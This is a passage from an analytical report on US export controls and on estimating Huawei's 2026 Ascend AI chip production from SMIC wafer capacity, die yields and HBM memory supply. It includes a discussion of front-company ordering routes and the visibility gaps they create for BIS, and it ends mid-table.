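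Under the 2023 rules, the sale needs a licence because each die has a TPP of about 6,400 and Sophgo is Chinese. But TSMC has to recognise that it is making an AI die. The warning about HBM and 50 billion transistors doesn't help much, since the die has about 44 billion transistors and no memory attached when it leaves TSMC. The die's size could still make TSMC suspicious, but if TSMC believes Sophgo, it ships the order and BIS receives no report.

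By mid-2025, TSMC must presume that Sophgo's die is an AI chip, because it is below the 16/14-nanometre node. A statement from Sophgo can't overturn that presumption, because a Chinese company can't be approved or authorised. The packaging company is also Chinese, so it can't vouch for the transistor count. If TSMC packaged the die itself, it would find about 44 billion transistors. TSMC therefore needs a licence, and BIS later confirmed that it was still enforcing the requirement for Chinese companies.

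The result is the same in December 2026, but without the doubt about enforcement. If TSMC applied for a licence, BIS would know the buyer, product and quantity before any dies left Taiwan. More probably, TSMC would refuse the order, and BIS might never learn of it.

Huawei would therefore have good reason to use a buyer that doesn't look Chinese. The table shows what would prompt TSMC to apply for a licence if a front company placed the order. The sale needs a licence in every case, because the front company's true parent is Chinese.

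| Buyer | Early 2024 | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophgo itself | Recognising the die | The presumption | The presumption |
| Front company in Singapore | Recognising the die and finding the Chinese parent | Finding the Chinese parent, or obeying the unenforced worldwide requirement | The presumption |
| Front company in Germany | Recognising the die and finding the Chinese parent | Finding the Chinese parent, or obeying the unenforced worldwide requirement | Finding the Chinese parent |

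The German company would be harder to set up than the one in Singapore because it would need a believable business and owners who could pass TSMC's checks. But Huawei has obtained millions of dies through an intermediary before, and a few hundred thousand more would justify considerable effort. If the company avoided authorised status and TSMC missed its Chinese parent, BIS would receive neither a licence application nor a quarterly report, and the order would appear only in TSMC's records.

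## Estimating how many logic dies Chinese factories make

SMIC doesn't report the dies it makes for Huawei to BIS, and it doesn't publish the number either. An analyst has to estimate it from the size of SMIC's factories and the way they work:

chips per year ≈ wafers started per month × 12 × share for the chip × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package

Yield is the share of dies that work. The analyst then has to shift the result later by the production time, because a wafer that SMIC starts in May may not become a finished chip until the following January.

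The table shows the inputs for the Ascend 950. The formula used earlier for the TSMC dies gives about 143 dies per wafer for a die of 400 square millimetres.

| Input | Value | Basis | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 | Industry analysts' estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity | Disputed; another figure is below 20,000 |
| Share for the Ascend 950 | About 4% | Worked back from an estimate of finished chips | Poor |
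| Dies per wafer | 143 | Geometry | Good |
| Yield | 50% | Assumption; press reports give figures as low as 20% | Poor |
| Dies per package | 2 | Huawei's design | Good |
| Production time | 8 months | One bank's estimate | Fair |

### How SMIC works without extreme-ultraviolet light

Foundries print circuits with a machine called a scanner, which shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. For their finest layers, TSMC and Samsung use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC uses older scanners with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres, which can't print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. SMIC's newest process, N+3, needs some lines only 32.5 nanometres apart.

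SMIC multiplies the lines after printing them, which lets it space them more closely than its scanner can print directly. In double patterning, the scanner prints widely spaced lines, and the factory coats the sides of each one with a thin film and then removes the line. This leaves two thin walls in place of each original line, and repeating the process leaves four.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, describe SemiAnalysis's teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3. They worked out that SMIC forms the transistors' fins with quadruple patterning, printing lines 128 nanometres apart to get fins about 32 nanometres apart. The lowest wiring layer appears to need quadruple patterning too, and the next two need double patterning.

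With this method, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV. But the extra steps need more masks, and every mask has to line up with the earlier patterns to within a few nanometres. Each extra step also takes time and adds another chance of ruining a die.

Part of SMIC's problem is that it has worse access to equipment than TSMC. Multiple patterning can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also used only DUV. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC developed N+3 with machines bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) reports that SMIC has trouble importing spare parts and that the switch to Chinese tools has made its production lines less stable.

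### Yield and the size of the die

The simplest yield formula is

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here *A* is the die's area and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. If defects fall at random, this is the probability that a die has none.

Suppose half of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies work. *D* is then 0.693 / 400, or about one defect for every 577 square millimetres. A die of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C, would have a yield of e^(−665/577), or about 32%. Huawei also gets fewer of the larger dies from each wafer, so the two effects add up:

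| Per wafer | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 32% | 50% |
| Good dies | 25 | 72 |
| Chips with two dies each | 13 | 36 |
| Total TPP of those chips | About 160,000 | About 290,000 |

Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, but under these assumptions a wafer of 950 dies produces nearly three times as many chips and about 1.8 times as much computing power. This gave Huawei a strong reason to choose smaller dies once it could no longer rely on TSMC's. The table uses the same defect density for both chips to isolate the effect of die size, but SMIC makes 910C dies on an older process, N+2, which probably has fewer defects than N+3.

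The formula slightly undercounts usable AI dies, because Huawei can still use some dies with faulty cores. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies without defects than the formula predicts. But a die with no defects may still be too slow or use too much power.

#### What SMIC's yield might be

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers seems to have measured the yield of the 950's dies. The Tom's Hardware article *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. CSIS had given a similar figure for SMIC's 7-nanometre production.

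Epoch AI instead starts from a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of those chips work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would work. The 18% is close to the two reported figures, but the match may be luck because the 70% is only an assumption.

A yield figure is almost useless without the die size. TrendForce wrote in December 2025 that N+3 yields were around 20%, but didn't say how large the die was. If the figure was for a 140-square-millimetre phone chip, only 1% of the 950's dies would work, and making a million 950s would take about 1.4 million wafers, roughly twice the higher estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026. The 20% must therefore be for much larger dies, or be wrong or out of date.

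TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concludes that N+3 is not viable for data-centre AI chips because yields on such large dies will be too low. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) instead suggests that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields and large volumes. The 950 is built this way, and according to Epoch AI one version has been in mass production since the first quarter of 2026, so the March conclusion looks too strong for dies of this size.

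A yield of 50% for the 950 is therefore possible but somewhat optimistic, unless it includes dies that Huawei sells with some parts disabled. An analyst should also try 20% and 35%.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan analysts estimate that SMIC takes about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished dies, and that packaging and assembly take another two. The Tom's Hardware article that reports this estimate, *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, gives 90 to 100 days for a comparable TSMC wafer and 30 to 60 days for packaging, so TSMC would need four to five months in all. A later Tom's Hardware article compares SMIC's eight months with about three at TSMC, but the TSMC figure seems to leave out packaging.

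Because of the delay, chips finished in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when its capacity was closer to 45,000 advanced wafers a month than 60,000. Using the capacity for December 2026 would overstate what SMIC could have delivered by then.

It also means that many wafers are always in production. If SMIC starts 2,500 wafers a month for the 950, about 20,000 are between the first step and the finished chip at any time, enough for about 700,000 chips at 50% yield. If SMIC agreed to start no more wafers, Huawei could still receive new chips for most of a year.

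### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They consider these estimates conservative. But according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported in February 2026 that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

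Some of this gap may arise because Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity. A factory with machines for 45,000 wafers can process many fewer while it installs equipment or waits for parts. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts China's capacity at 22 nanometres and below at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more in 2026. If that is right, 60,000 at 7 nanometres is too high, because some of the machines must be making older kinds of chip.

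SMIC's own figures don't show how many advanced wafers it can make. It reports total capacity in 8-inch wafers, although it makes advanced chips on 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The total was about 1.097 million a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to the industry website AnySilicon. Sixty thousand advanced wafers a month would count as 135,000 8-inch wafers, or about 12% of that total. SMIC also added capacity for about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month during the quarter. Growing from 45,000 advanced wafers a month to 60,000 in a year would require adding fewer than 4,000 a quarter, so SMIC could have done it. But the new machines may equally be making cheap chips for cars and appliances.

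SMIC has little spare capacity. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that the company's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity that quarter. This is a company-wide average, but if the advanced lines are similarly busy, SMIC can make more Ascend wafers only by adding equipment or by using capacity that now serves other customers.

### How much of the capacity goes to AI chips

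The share SMIC gives to Ascends is the hardest input to find, because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes it. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that this share was relatively small because small phone processors made better business sense.

A wafer holds about 450 of the 140-square-millimetre Kirin dies used in Huawei's phones, and at a 70% yield about 310 of them work. If Huawei sold 30 million phones with such a chip in a year, it would need about 95,000 wafers, three times as many as for a million 950s. Huawei could therefore greatly increase its output of AI chips without new machines by making somewhat fewer phones.

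Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu also depend on SMIC's N+2 process, according to TrendForce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the limited N+2 capacity a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascends by the end of 2025.

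These views are compatible if SMIC has enough wafers for Huawei, which the Chinese government favours, but far too few for everyone else. Cambricon reportedly wants to ship up to 300,000 of its best chips in 2026. If each needs one die of about 700 square millimetres and 20% of the dies work, that would take about 20,000 wafers, two-thirds of what Huawei needs to make more than three times as many 950s at a 50% yield.

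### Working the estimate

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Of these, 750,000 are the 950PR, which uses slower memory, and 320,000 are the 950DT, which uses HBM. The calculation runs backwards from there:

1. At two dies each, 1.07 million chips need 2.14 million good dies.
2. At 50% yield, SMIC has to make 4.28 million dies.
3. At 143 dies per wafer, that takes about 30,000 wafers.
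4. A capacity of 60,000 wafers a month is 720,000 a year, so the 950 takes about 4% of it.

This calculation tests whether SMIC could make enough logic dies to match Epoch AI's figure for 950s. On these assumptions, it easily could. The calculation doesn't provide an independent count of 950s, because Epoch AI based its figure mainly on the memory that Huawei could get.

Two corrections raise the share to about 7%. If a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, as CSIS's sources said of the 910C, Huawei needs 40,000 wafers. Allowing for the eight-month delay, the right capacity is also closer to 540,000 wafers a year. Epoch AI expects another 430,000 chips to be 910Cs. Some of their dies may come from the remaining TSMC stock, but if SMIC made all of them at a 32% yield, it would need 34,000 wafers before packaging losses, more than it would need for over twice as many 950s.

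#### The range

The next table shows how many million 950s SMIC could make from a year's wafers at 60,000 a month, before packaging losses.

| Share of capacity | 20% yield | 35% yield | 50% yield | 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| One third | 3.4 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 12.0 |

The range is very wide, and the share matters more than the yield. Raising the yield from 35% to 70% would double SMIC's output but might take years. SMIC could double the share much faster by turning away other customers, if its lines can switch between products, and an outsider might not notice for months.

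The bottom row also represents all of SMIC's output if it makes only 20,000 advanced wafers a month, as Nikkei's figure implies. At 20% yield, 1.07 million 950s would then take about 75,000 wafers, or 31% of the year's total, rising to about 42% with packaging losses. SMIC could still make them, but it would have to make far fewer phone chips and chips for other designers. So the pessimistic inputs don't rule out Epoch AI's figure, although they leave much less spare capacity. The high figures are less believable because Huawei probably couldn't get enough memory for so many chips.

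#### Testing published claims

The same arithmetic can quickly catch mistakes. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies per month. But 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million of the 910C's dies, including defective ones. They may have meant millions per year. Tom's Hardware's summary gives several million chips a year, which fits much better because a year's 240,000 wafers would make about 3 million 910Cs at 32% yield.

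Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to raise its Ascend output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026. The story as carried by Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, breaks this down into 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. But the total includes dies that Huawei already had in stock, so treating it as SMIC's production and then adding the TSMC dies would count some of them twice.

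JP Morgan forecast lower production than SemiAnalysis. It expected Chinese factories to make 800,000 to 850,000 Huawei dies in 2026, measured as 700-square-millimetre dies. The same area of silicon would make about 1.4 million of the 950's smaller dies, enough for roughly 700,000 chips. That is about two-thirds of Epoch AI's figure, and the gap would shrink if the smaller dies had a higher yield.

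The inputs will soon need updating. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027. With an eight-month cycle, SMIC would have had to start the first wafers by about the middle of 2026. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use N+3 as well, so Huawei would have to get most of the chip's extra performance from larger dies or more of them. If each 960 had four dies like those in the 950, instead of two, a given number of wafers would make half as many chips.

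### Fabs outside SMIC

Huawei is also building its own manufacturing network, so an estimate based on SMIC could be too low. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2024 spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei has also backed SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools. Huawei bought some of the equipment to copy it, so its spending doesn't convert directly into wafer production.

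It is unclear who owns some of the fabs. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes an alleged network of at least 11 fabs under Huawei's effective control, some of which make memory. Huawei denies that the network exists. According to Nikkei, one company linked to Huawei, PengXinWei, is a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres.

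There appears to be no public figure for how many Ascend dies these fabs have made. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips except those from TSMC, but they also cited reports that the Huawei fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware wrote that Huawei's own fab was probably not yet good enough for data-centre chips. Once finished, two new Huawei plants could outproduce SMIC's comparable lines.

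Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is a better-documented addition. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Such licensing could make teardowns less useful, since dies made by two companies on the same process may look almost identical.

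It seems reasonable to count no Ascends from these other fabs in the central estimate for 2026, because a line that started volume production in December 2026 would deliver few finished chips before August 2027. After that, even a small fab could add a lot to the total. At 50% yield, 2,500 wafers a month would match Epoch AI's entire 2026 figure for the 950. A new fab would probably have a lower yield at first, but even at 20% it would need only about 6,200 wafers a month.

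### What US tool licences add

BIS may have no licence file for an Ascend die, but it has files on some of the machines that make such dies. SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020, and since then sellers have needed a licence to send it anything subject to the EAR. With enough of the resulting applications, an analyst could estimate a factory's maximum capacity:

wafers per month ≈ machines × wafer passes per machine per month ÷ passes each wafer needs

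An ion implanter, for example, fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Suppose one handles 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, which gives about 115,000 passes a month. If each wafer needs 40 passes, the machine can support about 2,900 wafers a month. These numbers are only illustrative, but the method is sound if the analyst repeats it for each kind of machine, because the kind in shortest supply limits production.

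US export files don't cover all the machines that Chinese chip factories use. Lithography scanners come mainly from ASML, so any licences for them would usually be in Dutch files. Patel and colleagues write that ASML's NXT:1980 model can make 7-nanometre-class chips and that ASML can ship it to some SMIC sites. Japan and the Netherlands have often followed new US controls months later or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Chinese-made tools leave no foreign record. Many machines can also make both old and advanced chips, so a licence for a factory that makes car chips may not show what its machines are used for later.

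#### The Applied Materials shipments

The records also omit American machines that they should include. The Applied Materials settlement covered about $126 million of ion implanters for SMIC, according to BIS (2026). Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), a law firm's note, lists 56 re-exports or attempted re-exports between November 2020 and July 2022, all without the required licences.

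Applied Materials partly built the machines in the United States, then sent them with further components to its Korean subsidiary, which assembled and tested them and shipped them to SMIC. The company reasoned that this work had "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean goods, which might fall outside US jurisdiction. BIS rejected this reasoning because production had begun in the United States and the work in Korea added few or no foreign parts.

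An analyst who had read every licence for SMIC in 2022 would have found none of these shipments. US customs data might have shown parts going to Korea, but a shipment from a company to its own Korean factory would have looked ordinary. The settlement gave the first official total in February 2026, more than three years after the last shipment. It also requires the company to conduct two internal audits of its sales of chipmaking equipment to China and report the findings to BIS, which may reveal other omissions.

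The case doesn't show how much SMIC's capacity grew, because some of the 56 were only attempts and the machines could have gone to lines making older chips. One case also can't establish what share of all tool sales went unrecorded. But the seller was the largest American equipment maker and the buyer was already on the Entity List, so these sales should have been among the easier ones for BIS to monitor. Sales to a fab that works for Huawei under another name are harder to monitor, because a supplier that believes the fab makes only simpler chips may not apply for a licence.

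## Checking the estimate against memory supply

Even if SMIC could make every logic die that Huawei wants, Huawei would still need memory to go with them. Memory therefore sets a second limit:

chips = stacks of HBM × share of packages that survive ÷ stacks per chip

A stack is one finished unit of HBM, usually eight or twelve memory dies high. Few companies can make one, so an analyst has to follow only SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and a handful of Chinese firms. SK Hynix took 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to the market research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

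The memory check doesn't rely on the weakest inputs to the wafer estimate, SMIC's yield and the share of its capacity that goes to Ascends. But it isn't fully independent, because SemiAnalysis supplied many of the figures for both the check and the estimate, and an error about packaging losses would shift both limits in the same direction.

Decent evidence suggests that memory has been the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues note that in the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company couldn't meet demand even within China. Huawei also cut the largest planned system for its next chip from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited in *中國輝達？* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, blame the cut on production capacity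 and HBM supply, though it could have other causes, such as the difficulty of networking so many chips.

### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, nearly all of it before the US controls of December 2024 took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Those 7 million stacks contain at least 56 million memory dies, a surprisingly large number for one month. Samsung probably shipped many of the stacks from inventory, since it had struggled to sell its HBM to Western makers of AI chips.

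Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so 13 million stacks would supply about 1.6 million chips. That is the limit for all of China before packaging losses, and some of the memory went to other companies or into the older 910B, which needs only four stacks.

Epoch AI works out what remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and that 80% of packages survived assembly:

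| Step | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Entered China before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 |
| Used in 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the stockpile unused.

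The remainder is very sensitive to Huawei's share because it is a small difference between two large numbers. It would rise from 280,000 to 410,000 if Huawei got 90% of the stockpile, and fall to almost nothing if Huawei got 60%. Epoch AI also takes its starting figure of 13 million from SemiAnalysis, so there is really only one public estimate of the stockpile.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the foreign memory left by late 2026. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of it during 2026. If Huawei used it at a steady rate over the year, about 400,000 of its 10.4 million stacks would be left by December.

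### Smuggled memory since the controls

After the controls took effect, some foreign HBM still reached China, but the public evidence on quantities is poor. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory could supply 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 and calls the estimate highly speculative. It looked at two distributors whose revenue had risen sharply, treated the excess revenue as sales of restricted HBM, and converted it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each. Patel and colleagues believed that this trade had stopped by September 2025, though they allowed for other sources.

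*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises the most recent account, a story from the news site The Information. According to the story, Huawei has told some customers that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E, a memory generation used in many current AI chips, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. The story relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes.

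If a "unit" is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000 at the street broker's price of $4,000 each, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for about $20,000. Few buyers would pay that much for memory if they had another source. The price also casts doubt on converting the distributors' revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte, since $4,000 for a 24-gigabyte stack is about $167 per gigabyte. The distributors may have charged much less than a street broker does. But if their prices rose too, the same revenue would represent much less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 chips would be too high.

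High prices for HBM3E don't prove that Huawei has used up its old stockpile. Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, which the 950DT can't use, so HBM3E could be scarce while Huawei still had HBM2E left.

If Huawei's customers start buying their own memory, Huawei's memory orders will also become a worse guide to its chip output. Even an analyst who obtained those orders would miss every chip whose memory the customer bought.

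### How much HBM China makes

The main domestic source is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers CXMT could process each month at the end of 2025 were for HBM. They expect its HBM capacity to grow to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

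CXMT has good commercial reasons to expand HBM production slowly. Ordinary DRAM is in short supply worldwide, and the company's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM. About 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary products, and its listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect HBM production to grow anyway because they think the government will push for it.

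Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the memory dies CXMT makes for HBM work and that 70% of the stacks built from them do, for an overall yield of about 25%. Stacking is hard because the dies are thin and can crack or warp, and one bad die or bond can ruin the whole stack.

#### From wafers to Ascends

Epoch AI combines the wafer figures with four further assumptions:

- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026.
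- XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT, and all of it goes to Huawei.
- It takes five months to turn a memory wafer into a finished Ascend.
- The 950DTs that Huawei ships in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory in four stacks, although Huawei also lists a 144-gigabyte version.

The result is about 240,000 950DTs from domestic HBM in 2026. A rough reconstruction gets close to this:

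1. Because of the five-month delay, chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started 4,000 a month until December and then increased steadily towards 30,000, that is about 106,000 wafers.
2. If each memory die has an area of 120 square millimetres, a wafer holds about 500 of them, which makes 53 million dies.
3. At a 24.5% yield and eight dies per stack, CXMT makes about 1.6 million good stacks.
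4. Huawei gets 1.2 million of those and another 160,000 from XMC.
5. At four stacks per chip and 80% packaging survival, that makes about 280,000 950DTs.

The delay matters a great deal. Someone who multiplied the year-end rate of 30,000 wafers by 12 would start with 360,000 wafers and get more than three times as many chips. The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change to the reconstruction | 950DTs from domestic HBM in 2026 |
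|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Overall yield of 20% | 230,000 |
| Overall yield of 30% | 340,000 |
| Huawei gets half of CXMT's HBM | 190,000 |
| CXMT reaches 60,000 HBM wafers a month by December | 440,000 |
| CXMT stays at 5,000 a month until July 2026 | 150,000 |

The 60,000 figure comes from Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (May 2026), which reported that CXMT was moving about a fifth of its output to HBM3. That figure looks more like a target than a measurement.

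Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That range is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 only by coincidence, because a 910C needs eight stacks and this 950DT needs four. Two million stacks would be enough for up to 500,000 950DTs, so Epoch AI's figure implies that CXMT makes considerably less HBM than Patel and colleagues forecast.

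#### News from autumn 2026

CXMT's progress has been slower than it once appeared. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei by October 2025, with a large-scale launch planned for 2026. By January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described delays to mass production. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E.

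The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported around the end of August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. On 28 October Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume.

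With a five-month delay, HBM3E from a wafer that CXMT started in November won't be in an Ascend before about April 2027. Any 950DTs that Huawei finishes in 2026 with domestic memory must use stacks from earlier, smaller production. If 80% survive packaging, 240,000 chips would need about 1.2 million stacks, which is hard to reconcile with the autumn reports unless "volume" there means production closer to SK Hynix's scale. The estimate now looks somewhat high, and 150,000 seems a sensible low case.

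The HBM that Huawei sells under its own brand could push the number back up. Downing notes that Huawei doesn't name the source of this memory. If some of it comes from the fabs that Huawei allegedly controls, a model based on CXMT and XMC would not count it. JHICC, in Fujian, also makes HBM2E, but TrendForce considers its output small and mainly useful for testing and niche needs.

The limit should loosen quickly if CXMT follows the projected path. The same calculation for chips finished in 2027 gives about 385,000 wafers, more than three times the 2026 figure, even if yields don't improve. Better yields would help further, although the 144-gigabyte version of the 950DT needs taller stacks, with 50% more memory dies per chip. Stacking may also limit output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, because a factory that makes enough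 memory dies may not be able to assemble them all.

### The Ascend 950PR gets around the limit

A count based only on HBM would miss about half of Huawei's expected output in 2026. The company reportedly plans to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably don't use conventional HBM. Epoch AI thinks their memory is close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

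#### The evidence

The 950PR has the same 128 gigabytes of memory as the 910C but moves data at half the rate, which suggests that its memory is not HBM. In a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory modules also sit too far from the logic dies for HBM, which needs thousands of very short connections.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM. The planned 750,000 chips need 96 million gigabytes of memory, or 4 million 24-gigabyte stacks. That is about two and a half times CXMT's usable HBM for the whole year, as estimated in the reconstruction above. But if a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields about 1,500 gigabytes, the same amount of memory takes about 64,000 wafers, less than 2% of CXMT's annual capacity.

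Huawei, by contrast, promised in-house HBM when it announced the chip in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. The finished product uses Huawei's "HiBL 1.0" memory, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* calls proprietary HBM. The Atlas 350 is a card built around the 950PR, with 112 gigabytes of memory. But TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, describes HiBL as a cheaper alternative to HBM3E and HBM4E, and calls the 950DT's faster "HiZQ 2.0" memory HBM.

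Epoch AI acknowledges that HiBL could be a custom hybrid that CXMT designed for Huawei. A teardown should settle the question. For estimating the number of chips, what the memory is called matters less than whether making it uses up scarce HBM capacity. It seems not to, because estimates of CXMT's production would have to be far too low if HiBL were true HBM from Chinese factories.

#### What slower memory costs

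How much the 950PR's slower memory reduces its performance depends on the task. A chatbot first processes the user's whole prompt, a stage called prefill. The chip can process many tokens (words or parts of words) each time it reads part of the model from memory, so its computing speed matters most. The chatbot then produces its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. The chip has to read the model again for each token, so memory speed matters more.

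If a 950PR holds 100 gigabytes of a model, its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second lets it read all of that data 16 times a second, so it can produce at most 16 tokens a second for each user. With the same amount of data, the 950DT's 4 terabytes per second raises the maximum to 40. Serving many users at once produces more tokens per read, but the 950PR still has less bandwidth to share among them.

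Huawei markets the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Patel and colleagues go further and consider LPDDR unsuitable for serving models on a large scale or for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the results.

The 950PR's memory doesn't seem a good enough reason to leave 750,000 chips out when judging a limit on AI training. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes per second. The 950PR has roughly half that bandwidth and half the H100's computing power, so the balance between the two is almost the same, and companies have trained many large models on H100s. Huawei's software and the connections between chips may still make training on 950PRs difficult. But even if a company used them only for prefill, they would free its HBM chips for other work.

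Huawei's published plans include no further chips of this kind through 2029. But plans can change when memory is scarce, so an analyst should check which type of memory each new model uses before applying an HBM limit to it.

### Applying both limits to each model

The rule is to find the lower of the logic limit and the memory limit for each model, then add the results:

total = sum over models of min(logic limit, memory limit)

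Comparing total logic with total memory gives the wrong answer because the parts aren't interchangeable. The old 16-gigabyte stacks fit the 910C but not the 950DT, which needs at least 24 gigabytes in each of its four positions. But the 950PR and 950DT share a logic die, so they draw on the same supply of dies.

The table applies the rule to 2026, using Epoch AI's figures for HBM. The logic limits are round numbers for illustration, and all figures are for finished chips. For the 950PR's memory, the table assumes that CXMT could spare a tenth of its wafers.

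| Model | Logic limit | Memory limit | Lower of the two |
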